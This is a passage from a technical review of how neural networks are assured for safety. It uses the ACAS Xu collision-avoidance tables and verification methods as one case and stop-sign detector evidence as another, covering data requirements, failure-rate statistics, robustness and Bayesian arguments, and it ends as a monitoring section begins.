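| Direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | $\theta$ | 39 |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | $\psi$ | 39 |
| Speed of the ownship | $v_{own}$ | 12 |
| Speed of the intruder | $v_{int}$ | 12 |
| Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | $\tau$ | 10 |
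| Previous advisory | $a_{prev}$ | 5 |

These values combine into about 449 million states. For each state, the tables hold an expected cost for each of the five advisories, and ACAS Xu issues the advisory with the lowest cost. At two bytes per cost, the tables need about 4.5 GB. A current flight management computer may have only 512 MB of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

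Engineers computed the costs in advance from a model of how aircraft are likely to move. They assigned a large cost to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and smaller costs to alerts. An algorithm then worked out the cost $Q(s,a)$ of each advisory $a$ in each state $s$ by repeatedly applying

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

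Here $c$ is the immediate cost, $T$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next, and $\gamma$ is a factor that gives later costs less weight. The finished tables contain an answer for every state on the grid, even though nobody wrote rules for when to turn.

In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues replaced an early version of the table with a single network of 600,000 parameters, which took up a thousandth of the space. A later design uses 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of $\tau$. Many researchers have since used these 45 networks to test verification methods.

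### Training on the whole table

When the correct function is already known, developers want the network to memorise its examples instead of generalising from them. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) trained and evaluated their networks on all the data and welcomed overfitting, because they wanted the networks to match the ACAS-Xu lookup table as closely as possible.

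High average agreement can still be misleading. When the intruder is more than 10,000 feet away, about 95% of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict", so a network that always gave that advisory would be right about 95% of the time. Within 5,000 feet, only 15% are "clear of conflict". Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables and found that the networks matched 92% to 99% of the "clear of conflict" entries, but only 57% to 70% of the entries that require a turn.

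Some of this disagreement may come from changes to the tables. The 2016 table had 120 million states, about a quarter of the number that Boniol and colleagues used, and the 45 networks date from an early prototype. In their own comparison, Julian and colleagues matched 90% to 94% of the turning advisories when they penalised errors that could change which advisory has the lowest cost, but only 72% to 74% when they used ordinary squared error.

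Damour and colleagues found that some costs rise very quickly from 0 to 15,000 when the intruder is within 5,000 feet. A continuous network cannot reproduce a true jump, but the advisory depends only on which cost is lowest, so a network can get the costs wrong and still give the same advisory as the table.

### Checking the network box by box

An aircraft's position rarely coincides with a grid point. Damour and colleagues therefore wanted a guarantee for the space between the points as well, and they established it in five steps:

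1. **Divide the input space into boxes.** The sides of each box run between neighbouring grid values. One box might contain distances from 7,000 to 9,000 feet and a small range of directions and headings.
2. **Collect the table's advisories for each box.** These are the advisories at its corners.
3. **Try a fast check.** A tool called DeepPoly calculates bounds on the network's outputs over the whole box.
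4. **Try slower, more precise checks on the remaining boxes.** The solvers Reluplex and Planet look for a point in the box at which the network breaks the rule.
5. **Store the failures.** Boxes that still fail go into a "safety net", which contains the table's entries for them.

The rule for a box $l$ is that the network must not issue any advisory there that the table does not have for that box:

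$$\text{decisions}_{NN}(l) \subseteq \text{decisions}_{table}(l)$$

Suppose the table has "weak left" at every corner of a box. If DeepPoly calculates that the network's cost for "weak left" stays between 10 and 14 in the box and all its other costs stay above 15, "weak left" always has the lowest cost, so the network always chooses it there and the box passes. If the bounds overlap, the result is "unknown", because DeepPoly's bounds may be wider than the range of costs the network produces. Reluplex and Planet can then determine whether the network always chooses "weak left" in the box by considering whether individual ReLU units are active or inactive, which takes much longer.

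The division produces about 36.8 million five-dimensional boxes. Damour and colleagues reduced this to 304,000 three-dimensional boxes by considering only aircraft already at the same altitude ($\tau = 0$) and fixing the speeds at 438 feet per second for the ownship and 414 for the intruder. DeepPoly took 14 to 16 minutes, depending on the network, and the slower solvers took another 48 to 63 hours. DeepPoly had the most difficulty where the costs of different advisories are close together, which is also where ACAS Xu commands turns.

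There are 121 combinations of speed intervals. If each took as long to check as the fixed speeds did, the full check would take eight to eleven months on the same equipment, although engineers could run many boxes in parallel. Damour and colleagues justify the fixed speeds by saying they are usually the worst case and that decisions are similar when an aircraft flies more slowly. They do not prove this, and other researchers later found collisions at very different speeds.

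In 87% of the boxes, the table has only one advisory, so a network that passes must agree with it exactly. In the other 13%, if some corners have "strong left" and others "strong right", the network may choose either anywhere in the box, even at a corner where the table has the opposite turn. In these boxes, the rule guarantees only that the network will give one of the table's nearby outputs, although Damour and colleagues claim to guarantee the same outputs as the table.

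### The hybrid controller and its assurance case

In flight, a small conventional program called the check module determines which box the aircraft is in. If the box passed, the controller uses the network's advisory. If the box failed, the controller looks up the advisory in the safety net. Most fallback designs depend on detecting an error as it happens, but here engineers know which boxes failed before the flight.

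The safety net can be small. Damour and colleagues describe each failed box by two opposite corners, which takes 24 bytes. The older networks have about 40,600 failed boxes, which take up 974 kB in total. Each of the two new designs the team chose has around 170, which take up about 4 kB.

The team's assurance case has 120 elements and covers the development of the whole ACAS Xu subsystem. It uses a notation similar in purpose to GSN, with claims, reasoning, evidence and "backing", which explains why the reasoning is reliable. Authors can also add "defeaters", circumstances in which a conclusion might be false.

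The case divides the controller into learned and non-learned items. The networks follow the draft process from SAE and EUROCAE's joint group on AI, while the check module and safety net follow DO-178C for software and DO-254 for hardware, which are established guidance. The table provides the functional requirements for both parts. The engineers must show that each item matches the table wherever the controller uses that item, and that the check module switches correctly. An error in the check module could let through a bad advisory in a box the engineers had already identified, so this small program needs strong evidence of its own.

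For robustness, Damour and colleagues adopt a claim from earlier work that engineers should identify and mitigate the situations their subsystem cannot handle. The list of failed boxes is the evidence that these situations have been identified, and the switch to the table is the mitigation. To support the claim that the requirements are right, they point out that aviation authorities have accepted the standardised tables. But they add the defeater that standardised data may not be enough to demonstrate conformity, and answer it with simulations comparing flights under the hybrid controller with flights under the original tables.

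Some members of the team developed this into reusable argument patterns. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) warn that parts of their argument may have to change once the standards group publishes its final objectives.

### Checking every grid point

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simpler systems, HCAS and VCAS. Julian and Kochenderfer had released both as open-source systems in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). The two systems were inspired by early versions of ACAS X, parts of which were not public. HCAS issues the same five turning advisories as ACAS Xu, but at fixed aircraft speeds. VCAS issues nine vertical advisories, such as "do not climb" and "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more".

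Christensen and colleagues run each network at every grid point, rather than over boxes, and store the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. They compared three activation functions, 2 to 7 hidden layers and 25 to 200 units per layer, with five training runs for each combination. Networks with 3 to 5 hidden layers of 50 to 100 units worked best, and ReLU left fewer errors than the other two activation functions. Training the network to output 1 for the best advisory and 0 for the others also worked better than training it to reproduce all the costs. Damour and colleagues had found the opposite, and Christensen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in network design.

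| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Hidden layers and units per layer | 3 × 100 | 5 × 100 |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

With the corrections, the combined system is right at every grid point. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies several of EASA's learning assurance objectives, including the one that requires a bound on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs. They tested every input on the grid, so the bound is zero. The argument would work equally well for a very poor network, which would need more corrections. The evidence for the advisories therefore comes almost entirely from the table.

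Agreement at grid points does not show how a network behaves between them. Christensen and colleagues avoid this problem by rounding each input to the nearest grid point, so the network only receives grid points. But rounding can change the advisory. In HCAS, neighbouring directions are 9 degrees apart, or about 3,300 feet sideways at a distance of 21,000 feet. The original ACAS X design interpolates between the table's entries instead. Engineers would therefore have to show separately that the advisory for the nearest grid point is safe at the aircraft's real position.

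Both methods require a grid small enough to check completely. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid covering the full ACAS Xu standard would have about 1.2 billion states for each partition, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. Each additional input multiplies the number of states. Neither method would work for a stop-sign detector, which has far too many possible inputs and no table of correct answers.

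### Is the network still worth using?

Christensen and colleagues' safety nets are about eight times smaller than the score table for HCAS and five to six times smaller than the one for VCAS. Those tables take up 40.6 MB and 1.22 GB, according to Julian and Kochenderfer. Christensen and colleagues instead compare their nets with the 4 GiB table for the full ACAS X system, which makes the reductions about 860-fold for HCAS and 18-fold for VCAS.

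Even these tables contain the costs of all the advisories, whereas the safety nets return only the best one. A simple list of the best advisory at each grid point, with one byte per point, would need about 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, which is less than the safety nets need. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS safety net to 20 MiB, but a list with four bits per advisory would need only about 17 MiB. At this scale, the networks therefore save no memory over a list and add a component that is harder to assure.

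The full ACAS Xu tables are larger, but Boniol and colleagues compressed them without a network. They used binary decision diagrams, which find the advisory by testing the inputs' binary digits one at a time. When two branches would continue in the same way, the diagram stores the continuation only once. This saves a lot of space because large groups of neighbouring states have the same advisory. Each 944 MB table shrank to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB. The team checked the resulting program against every entry, so an assurance case for it needs no argument about approximation.

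A network can still be useful if the aircraft needs the costs. ACAS Xu uses them to choose an advisory when there are several intruders, and the decision diagrams do not contain them. It also uses them when the sensors leave the intruder's position uncertain. It then considers several possible states $s_i$, gives each a weight $b_i$, and chooses the advisory with the lowest weighted cost:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_i b_i\, Q(s_i, a)$$

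A network can match the table's best advisory in every state and still get this choice wrong. Suppose two positions are equally likely:

| | Table: left | Table: right | Network: left | Network: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Position B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Sum | 5 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

In both the table and the network, the best advisory is left at A and right at B. But when ACAS Xu combines the costs at A and B, the table's costs lead to a left turn and the network's to a right turn. The 2016 network's best advisory differed from the table's in only 2% of states, but its top two advisories, or their order, differed in 24%. Neither the box check nor the grid check covers these differences, because both compare only the best advisory for one state at a time.

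### When the table itself is wrong

A perfect copy of the table also reproduces its mistakes. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) examined the table of ACAS Xa, the airliner version, which issues vertical advisories. They assumed that both aircraft fly in straight lines as seen from above and that the pilot starts to follow an advisory within five seconds. For each advisory, they derived a formula for the positions from which following it would always prevent a near mid-air collision, and they proved the formula correct with theorem-proving software. They then compared the formulas with the table and found situations in which following the table's advisory could lead to a near mid-air collision.

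The formula rejects an advisory that is unsafe by itself, even if ACAS X could correct it a few seconds later. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate and does not prove that the aircraft would collide. The team gave its results to the developers of ACAS X while they were still working on the system.

Boniol and colleagues checked the later ACAS Xu tables against ten properties that other researchers had proposed for the 45 networks and proved for some of them. One property is that ACAS Xu commands a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Four of the ten properties fail in at least one of the five tables. Either the tables contain mistakes or the properties do not describe what a good collision-avoidance system should do, and comparing a network with a table cannot show which is the case.

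A network that departs from its table can be safer than the table. When Julian and colleagues simulated 1.5 million encounters, their network had an 18% lower probability of a near mid-air collision than the original table and issued fewer alerts. They suggest that the network smoothed out abrupt changes between the table's grid points. A safety net would remove any such improvement wherever it replaced the network's advisory with the table's.

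The table's main advantage for an assurance case is that the authorities have already accepted it. The argument includes separate claims that the network matches the table and that the table is safe, and the second claim needs its own evidence.

### Proofs about whole encounters

Engineers can also check directly whether an aircraft that follows the network's advisories could collide. The comparisons with the table are "open-loop", which means they cover a single use of the network. A "closed-loop" analysis covers the whole encounter, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's path and therefore changes the network's next input.

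Julian and Kochenderfer used reachability analysis. They divided the possible states into cells and used a verification tool to find every advisory that the network could issue in each cell. They then used limits on how the aircraft could move to calculate which cells could follow one second later, and repeated this second by second. If the set of reachable cells stops changing and has never included a collision cell, the aircraft is safe for all later time. The set includes every state that the aircraft could reach and some that it could not, so a successful proof is reliable, but a failed one does not show that a collision is possible.

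They proved both systems safe under limited assumptions, although their HCAS networks matched the table in only 97.9% of states and their VCAS networks in 94.9%. The HCAS proof required 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. For VCAS, they assumed that the intruder flies level. The proof held if the ownship's vertical acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but not by 6. If the pilot could be three seconds late in responding, they found possible collisions because VCAS kept reversing its advice. Preventing repeated reversals restored the proof. For HCAS, they could not prove safety with position errors of up to 5%.

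Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the original 45 networks by working backwards from collisions. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Even with these favourable assumptions, they usually found a collision within a minute. In one case, the ownship was already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft behind it, and the network turned it back into it. Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, a combination that Damour and colleagues' fixed speeds exclude. Bak and Tran did not test the original table, so it might have caused the same collisions.

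These collisions are hard to find by chance. Simulating 1.5 million random encounters at the same altitude produced 17 collisions on average. When the altitude difference was changing, there was on average one collision in about 21 million encounters.

Bak and Tran proved safety for an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after rounding the network's inputs to a grid. Rounding makes the network behave like a large table, so they only had to run it on each possible input instead of analysing its layers. The check took 32 minutes. The proof does not apply to the network without rounding. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, propose a more general approach that reuses results from control theory to prove safety over unlimited time.

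A closed-loop proof does not need a reference table, but it depends on a model of how the aircraft, pilot and intruder behave. Comparing a network with a table does not need this model because engineers already used one to make the table. Christensen and colleagues' safety nets also round their inputs, so engineers could apply Bak and Tran's method to them. This might reveal dangerous turns that came from the table, which no comparison with the table could detect.

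## How is the argument made when the correct function is known only from examples?

The developers of a stop-sign detector have no table of correct answers like the one for ACAS Xu, so they use example images labelled by people in place of a reference function. The detector's branch of the safety case therefore relies on the quality of the examples, the choice of model, and tests on images that the developers did not use to build the detector. These tests can support an estimate of the failure rate, but only for the mix of conditions in the test images.

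### What the data must be like

In stage 3 of AMLAS, developers write requirements for four properties of their data. Relevant data resemble what the component will receive in use. Accurate data have correct labels and no harmful errors from processing. Balanced data contain enough examples of each class, such as each type of road sign, and complete data cover all the conditions in the robustness requirement. Paterson and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical dataset for a car on UK roads:

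| Property | Requirement | How the dataset meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The images resemble those from the car's camera | The camera is different, but it performs similarly and has the same resolution |
| Relevance | All signs are ones found on UK roads | The images come from Germany, so developers remove those with signs that do not apply in the UK |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole stop sign, including any hidden part | Labellers receive training, and someone checks a random sample of boxes |
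| Balance | Each sign in the Highway Code appears equally often | Developers merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed limit signs |
| Completeness | Every viable combination of weather, light and sign condition appears | There are too few images of heavy rain, so developers add synthetic ones |

An assessor could question several of these answers. Germans drive on the right, so most signs in the images stand on the right of the road, whereas British signs mostly stand on the left. Removing foreign signs does not correct this difference. Synthetic rain helps only if it disturbs the image as real rain does, including drops on the lens. The rule about hidden parts matters because a detector that learns to box only the visible half of a sign may make the sign seem further away than it is.

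Balance can also conflict with relevance. Training on equal numbers of each sign helps the network learn the rare ones. But speed limit signs are far more common on real roads than deer warnings, so the error rate on a balanced dataset differs from the error rate on the road.

### Choosing a model and verifying it independently

Developers divide the data into three sets. They train and adjust networks on the development data and compare the finished candidates on the internal test data. Once they consider a network fit for release, it is verified on a third set, which people outside the development team collect and manage.

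Stage 4 covers the choice of model. The developers record each decision and its reasons in a log, which later serves as evidence. In the example, they choose YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, because others have used it successfully for driving. To save time, they start from the weights of a network built for an autonomous truck and argue that the scenes are similar enough. Training involves chance, so every run produces a different network. Several candidates meet the requirements, and the developers pick the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections.

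Choosing the candidate with the best test score makes it look better than it is. Suppose 100 candidates each miss 1% of signs, their errors are unrelated, and the developers test each one on 1,000 images. The average candidate misses ten signs, but there is a 64% chance that the best one misses three or fewer. In that case, the developers would report a miss rate of 0.3% or less for a network that misses 1%. A fresh set of images would probably reveal the difference, so there is a strong reason to keep the verification data away from the development team.

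In stage 5, the verification data must be accurate and relevant but need not be balanced or complete. Testers look for difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. If they cannot obtain photographs of such a case, they alter existing ones.

Paterson and colleagues use the example of showing that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a highly competent human driver. Testers add artificial fog of increasing strength $\epsilon$ to the images and find the level at which the detector's mean average precision falls below the required 0.90. In an illustrative graph, this happens when $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.5. If the car will normally drive in fog weaker than this, the developers may argue that the detector is robust enough. For a given image, the tool DeepCert can also prove that no artificial fog weaker than a certain $\epsilon$ causes a misclassification.

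However, $\epsilon$ is a setting in a formula that alters images, and someone has to establish what visibility in metres corresponds to 0.5. Real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones. If the formula spreads the same haze over the whole picture, it may obscure a sign 80 metres away less than real fog would. The graph has no data on human drivers, so the comparison with them needs a separate test.

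Testers choose difficult cases on purpose, so they can't use the detector's error rate on those cases to estimate how often it will fail on the road. To estimate that, they need a sample in which each condition appears about as often as it does in use.

### How many tests a failure rate needs

Suppose testers draw $n$ independent tests from the conditions of use and the detector passes them all. If its true failure probability per test is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

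$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. 300 tests without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1%, and a claim of at most one in a million requires about three million tests. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the one-in-a-million claim then requires about 4.7 million tests.

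Successive video frames are far from independent, so it is safer to count each new sign, rather than each frame, as one test. Recording three million frames at 30 frames per second takes only 28 hours, but if a car passes ten new stop signs a day, a fleet of 1,000 cars needs 300 days to pass three million. Someone also has to find out which signs the detector missed, perhaps from a map or by watching the recordings. If the developers retrain the network during this time, the count starts again.

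### When the mix of conditions changes

If condition $c$ makes up a share $w_c$ of the inputs and the failure rate in that condition is $p_c$, the overall failure rate is

$$p = \sum_c w_c\, p_c$$

A detector might fail on 0.5% of inputs in clear weather and 10% in fog. In a region where 5% of driving is in fog, its overall failure rate would be $0.95\times 0.5\% + 0.05\times 10\% = 0.975\%$. Where 30% is in fog, the rate would be 3.35%. The detector would therefore meet a requirement of at most 1% in the first region but not in the second. To calculate this before they sell the car in a foggier region, developers need the separate rates for clear weather and fog, not just the overall rate of 0.975%.

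Estimating a separate failure rate for each condition takes more tests. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is 0.1%, but if only 150 of those tests were in fog, the bound for fog is 2%. Establishing a bound of 0.1% for each of the stop-sign detector's 1,728 combinations of conditions would take 5.2 million tests, even if the detector never failed.

### Estimating performance by situation

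Some of these tests could come from cars already in use. In "shadow mode", a network processes real camera images but its output has no effect on the car, so it can collect evidence without causing harm. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose dividing the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keeping a running estimate for each one. After $r$ successes and $s$ failures in a situation, the estimated success rate $E$ and the uncertainty $u$ are

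$$E = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

With no data, the estimate is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. As results accumulate, the starting value matters less. If the car's estimated probability of rain is 80%, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of one in dry weather.

Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 uses of a component in eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates approached the true values. They then trained a recent detector, YOLOv12, on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images with labels for weather and time of day. These are the results for people in the validation images:

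| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure of 65.3% looks precise but does not show the poor result in fog. For fog at dawn or dusk, 22 independent trials would give a 95% range of roughly 10% to 44% under the same statistical model, all of it well below the rate in clear weather. Herd and colleagues are therefore too generous in listing this situation among those where performance seems adequate but data are scarce. The main weakness of this evidence is that the trials may not be independent. The validation set has 24,650 labelled people in about 10,000 images, so the 22 people in fog could come from just a few pictures.

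When Herd and colleagues combined the situations again, weighting each by how often it occurs, they got the same 65.3% but with 21 times as much uncertainty. The rates agree because the weights came from the same images. For a car in a foggier place, the weights would be different, which would change the result.

For very rare situations, the estimate mainly reflects the starting value. For example, the test images contained only one truck on a foggy night. The detector missed it, yet the estimated detection rate for this situation is 33%. The estimate's uncertainty is 0.67, which is too high for the estimate to be reliable.

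Wrong weather labels mix results from different situations. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved clear-day results into the record for fog at dawn, the estimate for fog rose noticeably. Their method also treats all misses alike, although missing a nearby pedestrian in full view is worse than missing a distant one behind a car. Old results count as much as new ones, so the estimate may lag if performance declines. With dozens of conditions, most situations would have almost no data.

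### Local robustness

Other researchers have examined much smaller regions, each of which surrounds a single image. A network $h$ is locally robust at an input $x$ if

$$h(x') = h(x) \quad\text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

This means the label stays the same as long as no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$. An input in this region that gets a different label is called an adversarial example. For small networks, a solver can sometimes prove that a region contains no adversarial examples.

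Local robustness by itself is weak evidence of safety, because a classifier that labels every picture "dog" is perfectly robust but useless. Researchers call a network "astute" in a region where it is both robust and correct. Even a proof of astuteness covers only slight changes to images that the testers already have. Two photographs of the same sign taken a second apart usually differ by much more than $\epsilon$ in many pixels.

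A yes-or-no verification result also does not show how common adversarial examples are. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, compared four image classifiers, each in a region around one image. A verification tool could not prove any of them robust. The team estimated by sampling that one network was wrong on 42% of its region, while each of the others was wrong on less than one input in $10^{18}$. The verification result was the same for the network with a clear problem as for the three whose errors hardly matter.

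### A reliability model with cells

Dong and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no answer with a probability and combine the probabilities from many regions. They call the result the probability of misclassification per random input, $\lambda$. If inputs from cell $i$ occur with probability $Op_i$ and the network gets a share $\lambda_i$ of them wrong, then

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i\, \lambda_i$$

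This is the same sum as for clear weather and fog, but with many tiny cells in place of weather conditions. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that all the inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. The distances between examples with different labels indicate how small this is.
2. Estimate how often inputs from each cell occur in use, by smoothing the distribution of the collected data.
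3. Sample inputs from each cell and count how many the network gets wrong.
4. Combine the results and calculate a confidence bound.

The team first applied this method to a challenge from Siemens Mobility in which a network classifies points in a square. They divided the square into 62,500 cells and estimated a failure rate of 0.489%, with an upper bound of 0.490%. The network's error on ordinary test points was 1.8%, almost four times as high. Dong and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that the network is robust, but it could also be low because the method misses some errors. If a cell contains no labelled data, the method uses the network's own majority answer as the correct label, so a network that is wrong throughout that cell gets a failure rate of zero there. The narrow confidence bound does not account for this kind of error.

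Photographs have far too many cells to check. For these, the team used a second neural network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimated how common each kind of image is from the compressed data, and sampled regions around a limited number of images. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses deliberately disturbed images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, the two measures rank the networks in opposite orders:

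| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on test images | 8.5% | 16.3% |
| Estimated failure rate $\lambda$ | 31.5% | 9.7% |

The regions allow every pixel to change by up to a tenth of its range, and the calculation treats all such changes as equally likely. A real camera produces some noise, but rarely this much in every pixel. The 31.5% figure predicts failures in use only if the inputs are that noisy. If they are mostly clean, the network with ordinary training is the better choice. For handwritten digits, the estimate is instead lower than the test error, at 0.047% for a network that gets 2.35% of test images wrong.

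The main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment in a tank and then docks. Dong and colleagues listed ways in which its parts could deviate from their intended behaviour and traced the consequences through a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident. In one branch, the detector misclassifies an object and the vehicle comes too close to it. Adversarial training reduced the detector's mean average precision on test images from 0.92 to 0.85 but also lowered its estimated failure rate. On a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs, it reduced precision from 0.99 to 0.80 overall and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues concluded that adversarial training can harm reliability if it reduces accuracy this much.

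They suggest basing the safety target for the underwater vehicle on the records of human divers and remote operators, but note that these may be lacking. The estimate therefore has no numerical target to meet. It also covers only classification, not whether the detector locates and tracks objects correctly and in time.

A safety case that uses the model has to justify seven assumptions:

- Inputs with different correct labels are a minimum distance apart, and the existing data are enough to estimate it.
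- The data represent the conditions of use.
- All inputs in a sufficiently small cell have the same correct label.
- The network does better than random guessing in every cell.
- Inputs are spread evenly within each cell.
- The estimates for different cells are independent.
- For images, most of the uncertainty comes from checking only a sample of regions.

Dong and colleagues discuss each of these assumptions. They admit that developers often collect balanced training data, which violates the second assumption, and suggest reweighting the data to match the conditions of use. They call the fourth a strong assumption if the network performs very poorly in some regions, and propose asking people to label more data there. For a medical model with only 11 inputs, their estimate agreed with the result of 100,000 random samples. This supports the calculation for small problems but does not show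 whether the assumptions hold for camera images.

### Combining tests with evidence from operation

A test result leaves out several things that affect safety in use. The car may leave the operational design domain, some labels may be wrong, and the component may warn the rest of the system about a doubtful output. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, give each of these its own claim in the assurance case and combine them in one formula. Apart from a negligible term, it is

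$$p_{\text{unsafe}} \le p_{\text{test}}\,(1-o)(1-d) + o\,(1-g)$$

Here $p_{\text{test}}$ is the upper bound on dangerous failures from testing, and $o$ is the probability that the car is outside its intended domain. The component detects a share $d$ of its dangerous failures and a share $g$ of the cases outside the domain. Kläs and colleagues assume that every undetected use outside the domain is a failure, because nobody can test such use representatively.

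Their illustration is a detector that decides whether a single image contains a stop sign. It may miss the sign without a warning in at most 0.2% of cases, and the evidence must support this with 99.99% confidence. On 100,000 images with stop signs, it must miss fewer than 149. Without the requirement for confidence, 200 misses would be acceptable. The limit on the tested failure rate then changes with each additional piece of evidence:

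| Evidence so far | Limit on $p_{\text{test}}$ | Limit if 0.1% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| The car is outside its domain 0.05% of the time | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Warnings catch at least 30% of misses | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| A position check catches half of the uses outside the domain | 0.25% | 0.15% |

The figure of 30% comes from a sample of about 200 misses, of which the component detected 85, or 42.5%. However, a sample of this size supports a claim of only about 30% at the required confidence. The position check uses GPS to detect when the car has left Germany, where the stop-sign detector is meant to work.

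Kläs and colleagues assume that each label error could hide a dangerous failure, so label errors greatly reduce the number of misses allowed. When the argument relies on tests alone, the network must have fewer than 64 misses instead of fewer than 149. The assumption is cautious but reasonable, since images that are hard for people to label are often hard for the network too.

These numbers are invented. In practice, the share of driving outside the domain would usually come partly from expert judgement, and the formula shows how much the claim depends on that judgement. If the car were outside Germany or otherwise outside its domain 0.5% of the time and this went unnoticed, the target of 0.2% could not be met even with a perfect detector.

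### From component evidence to a failure rate for the system

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* argues that proofs of local robustness may support claims about the network near particular inputs but do not by themselves justify a safety claim about the whole system. Test scores have a similar weakness. They measure errors on a dataset, but whether an error causes an accident depends on when it happens and what the rest of the system does.

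The framework's answer is to treat development evidence as a starting point and add operational data through conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure rate before the first test. Here the assessors state only what they can defend, for instance that they are 90% confident that the failure rate is at most $\epsilon$. The calculation then uses the least favourable distribution that fits this statement. If they have confidence $\theta$ in the bound $\epsilon$ and then observe $n$ uses without a failure, the odds that the rate is no higher than a less strict requirement $p_{\text{req}}$ are at least

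$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\left(\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-p_{\text{req}}}\right)^{n}$$

Suppose the requirement is at most one failure in a million uses, and before testing the assessors are 90% confident that the failure rate is at most one in ten million. They reach 95% confidence that the requirement is met after about 830,000 uses without a failure, compared with three million from testing alone. But if their initial confidence is only 50%, they need about 3.3 million. The development evidence reduces the testing needed only if it is strong, and robustness proofs and reviews can hardly justify a figure such as 90%. The inference assumes that uses are independent and conditions don't change, so more frequent fog would undermine it too.

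Dong and colleagues use the fault tree to connect the detector's failure rate with accidents. To make the inputs closer to independent, they count only the first frame in which each object appears. This avoids counting the same pipe hundreds of times, but murky water can still affect the detection of every object on a mission. A miss in the first frame may be harmless if the detector finds the object a moment later, and $\lambda$ does not measure how long errors persist.

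The objection is right about local proofs and test scores on their own. The replies turn them into a failure rate, but only by adding assumptions that become harder to defend as the target gets stricter. A good dataset can support a claim of 0.2% per image. For a claim of one in a million, a 0.1% rate of wrong labels would be a thousand times the allowed failure rate, however many images the developers tested. Either the developers would have to find and correct almost every wrong label, or the safety analysts would have to give the detector a less demanding target and rely on another part of the car, such as a second sensor that fails in different conditions.

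## What should be monitored while a trained network is in use?

A frozen network computes the same function throughout its service, but its safety case also depends on things that can change, such as the weather, the camera, the computer and the rules of the road. Each assumption that can fail in use therefore needs a monitor, which checks an observable signal and raises an alarm when the assumption no longer seems to hold. For slow changes, people can review the assumption regularly instead.

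### From assumptions to signals

In stage 6 of AMLAS, which concerns deployment, developers record these assumptions in a log. Paterson and colleagues include the hardware, the type of sensors, the software libraries, the inputs that the network is likely to receive, and ways to recognise that it is operating outside its safe scope. For the stop-sign detector, such a log could lead to these checks:

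| Assumption in the safety argument | Signal | Check |
|---|---|---|
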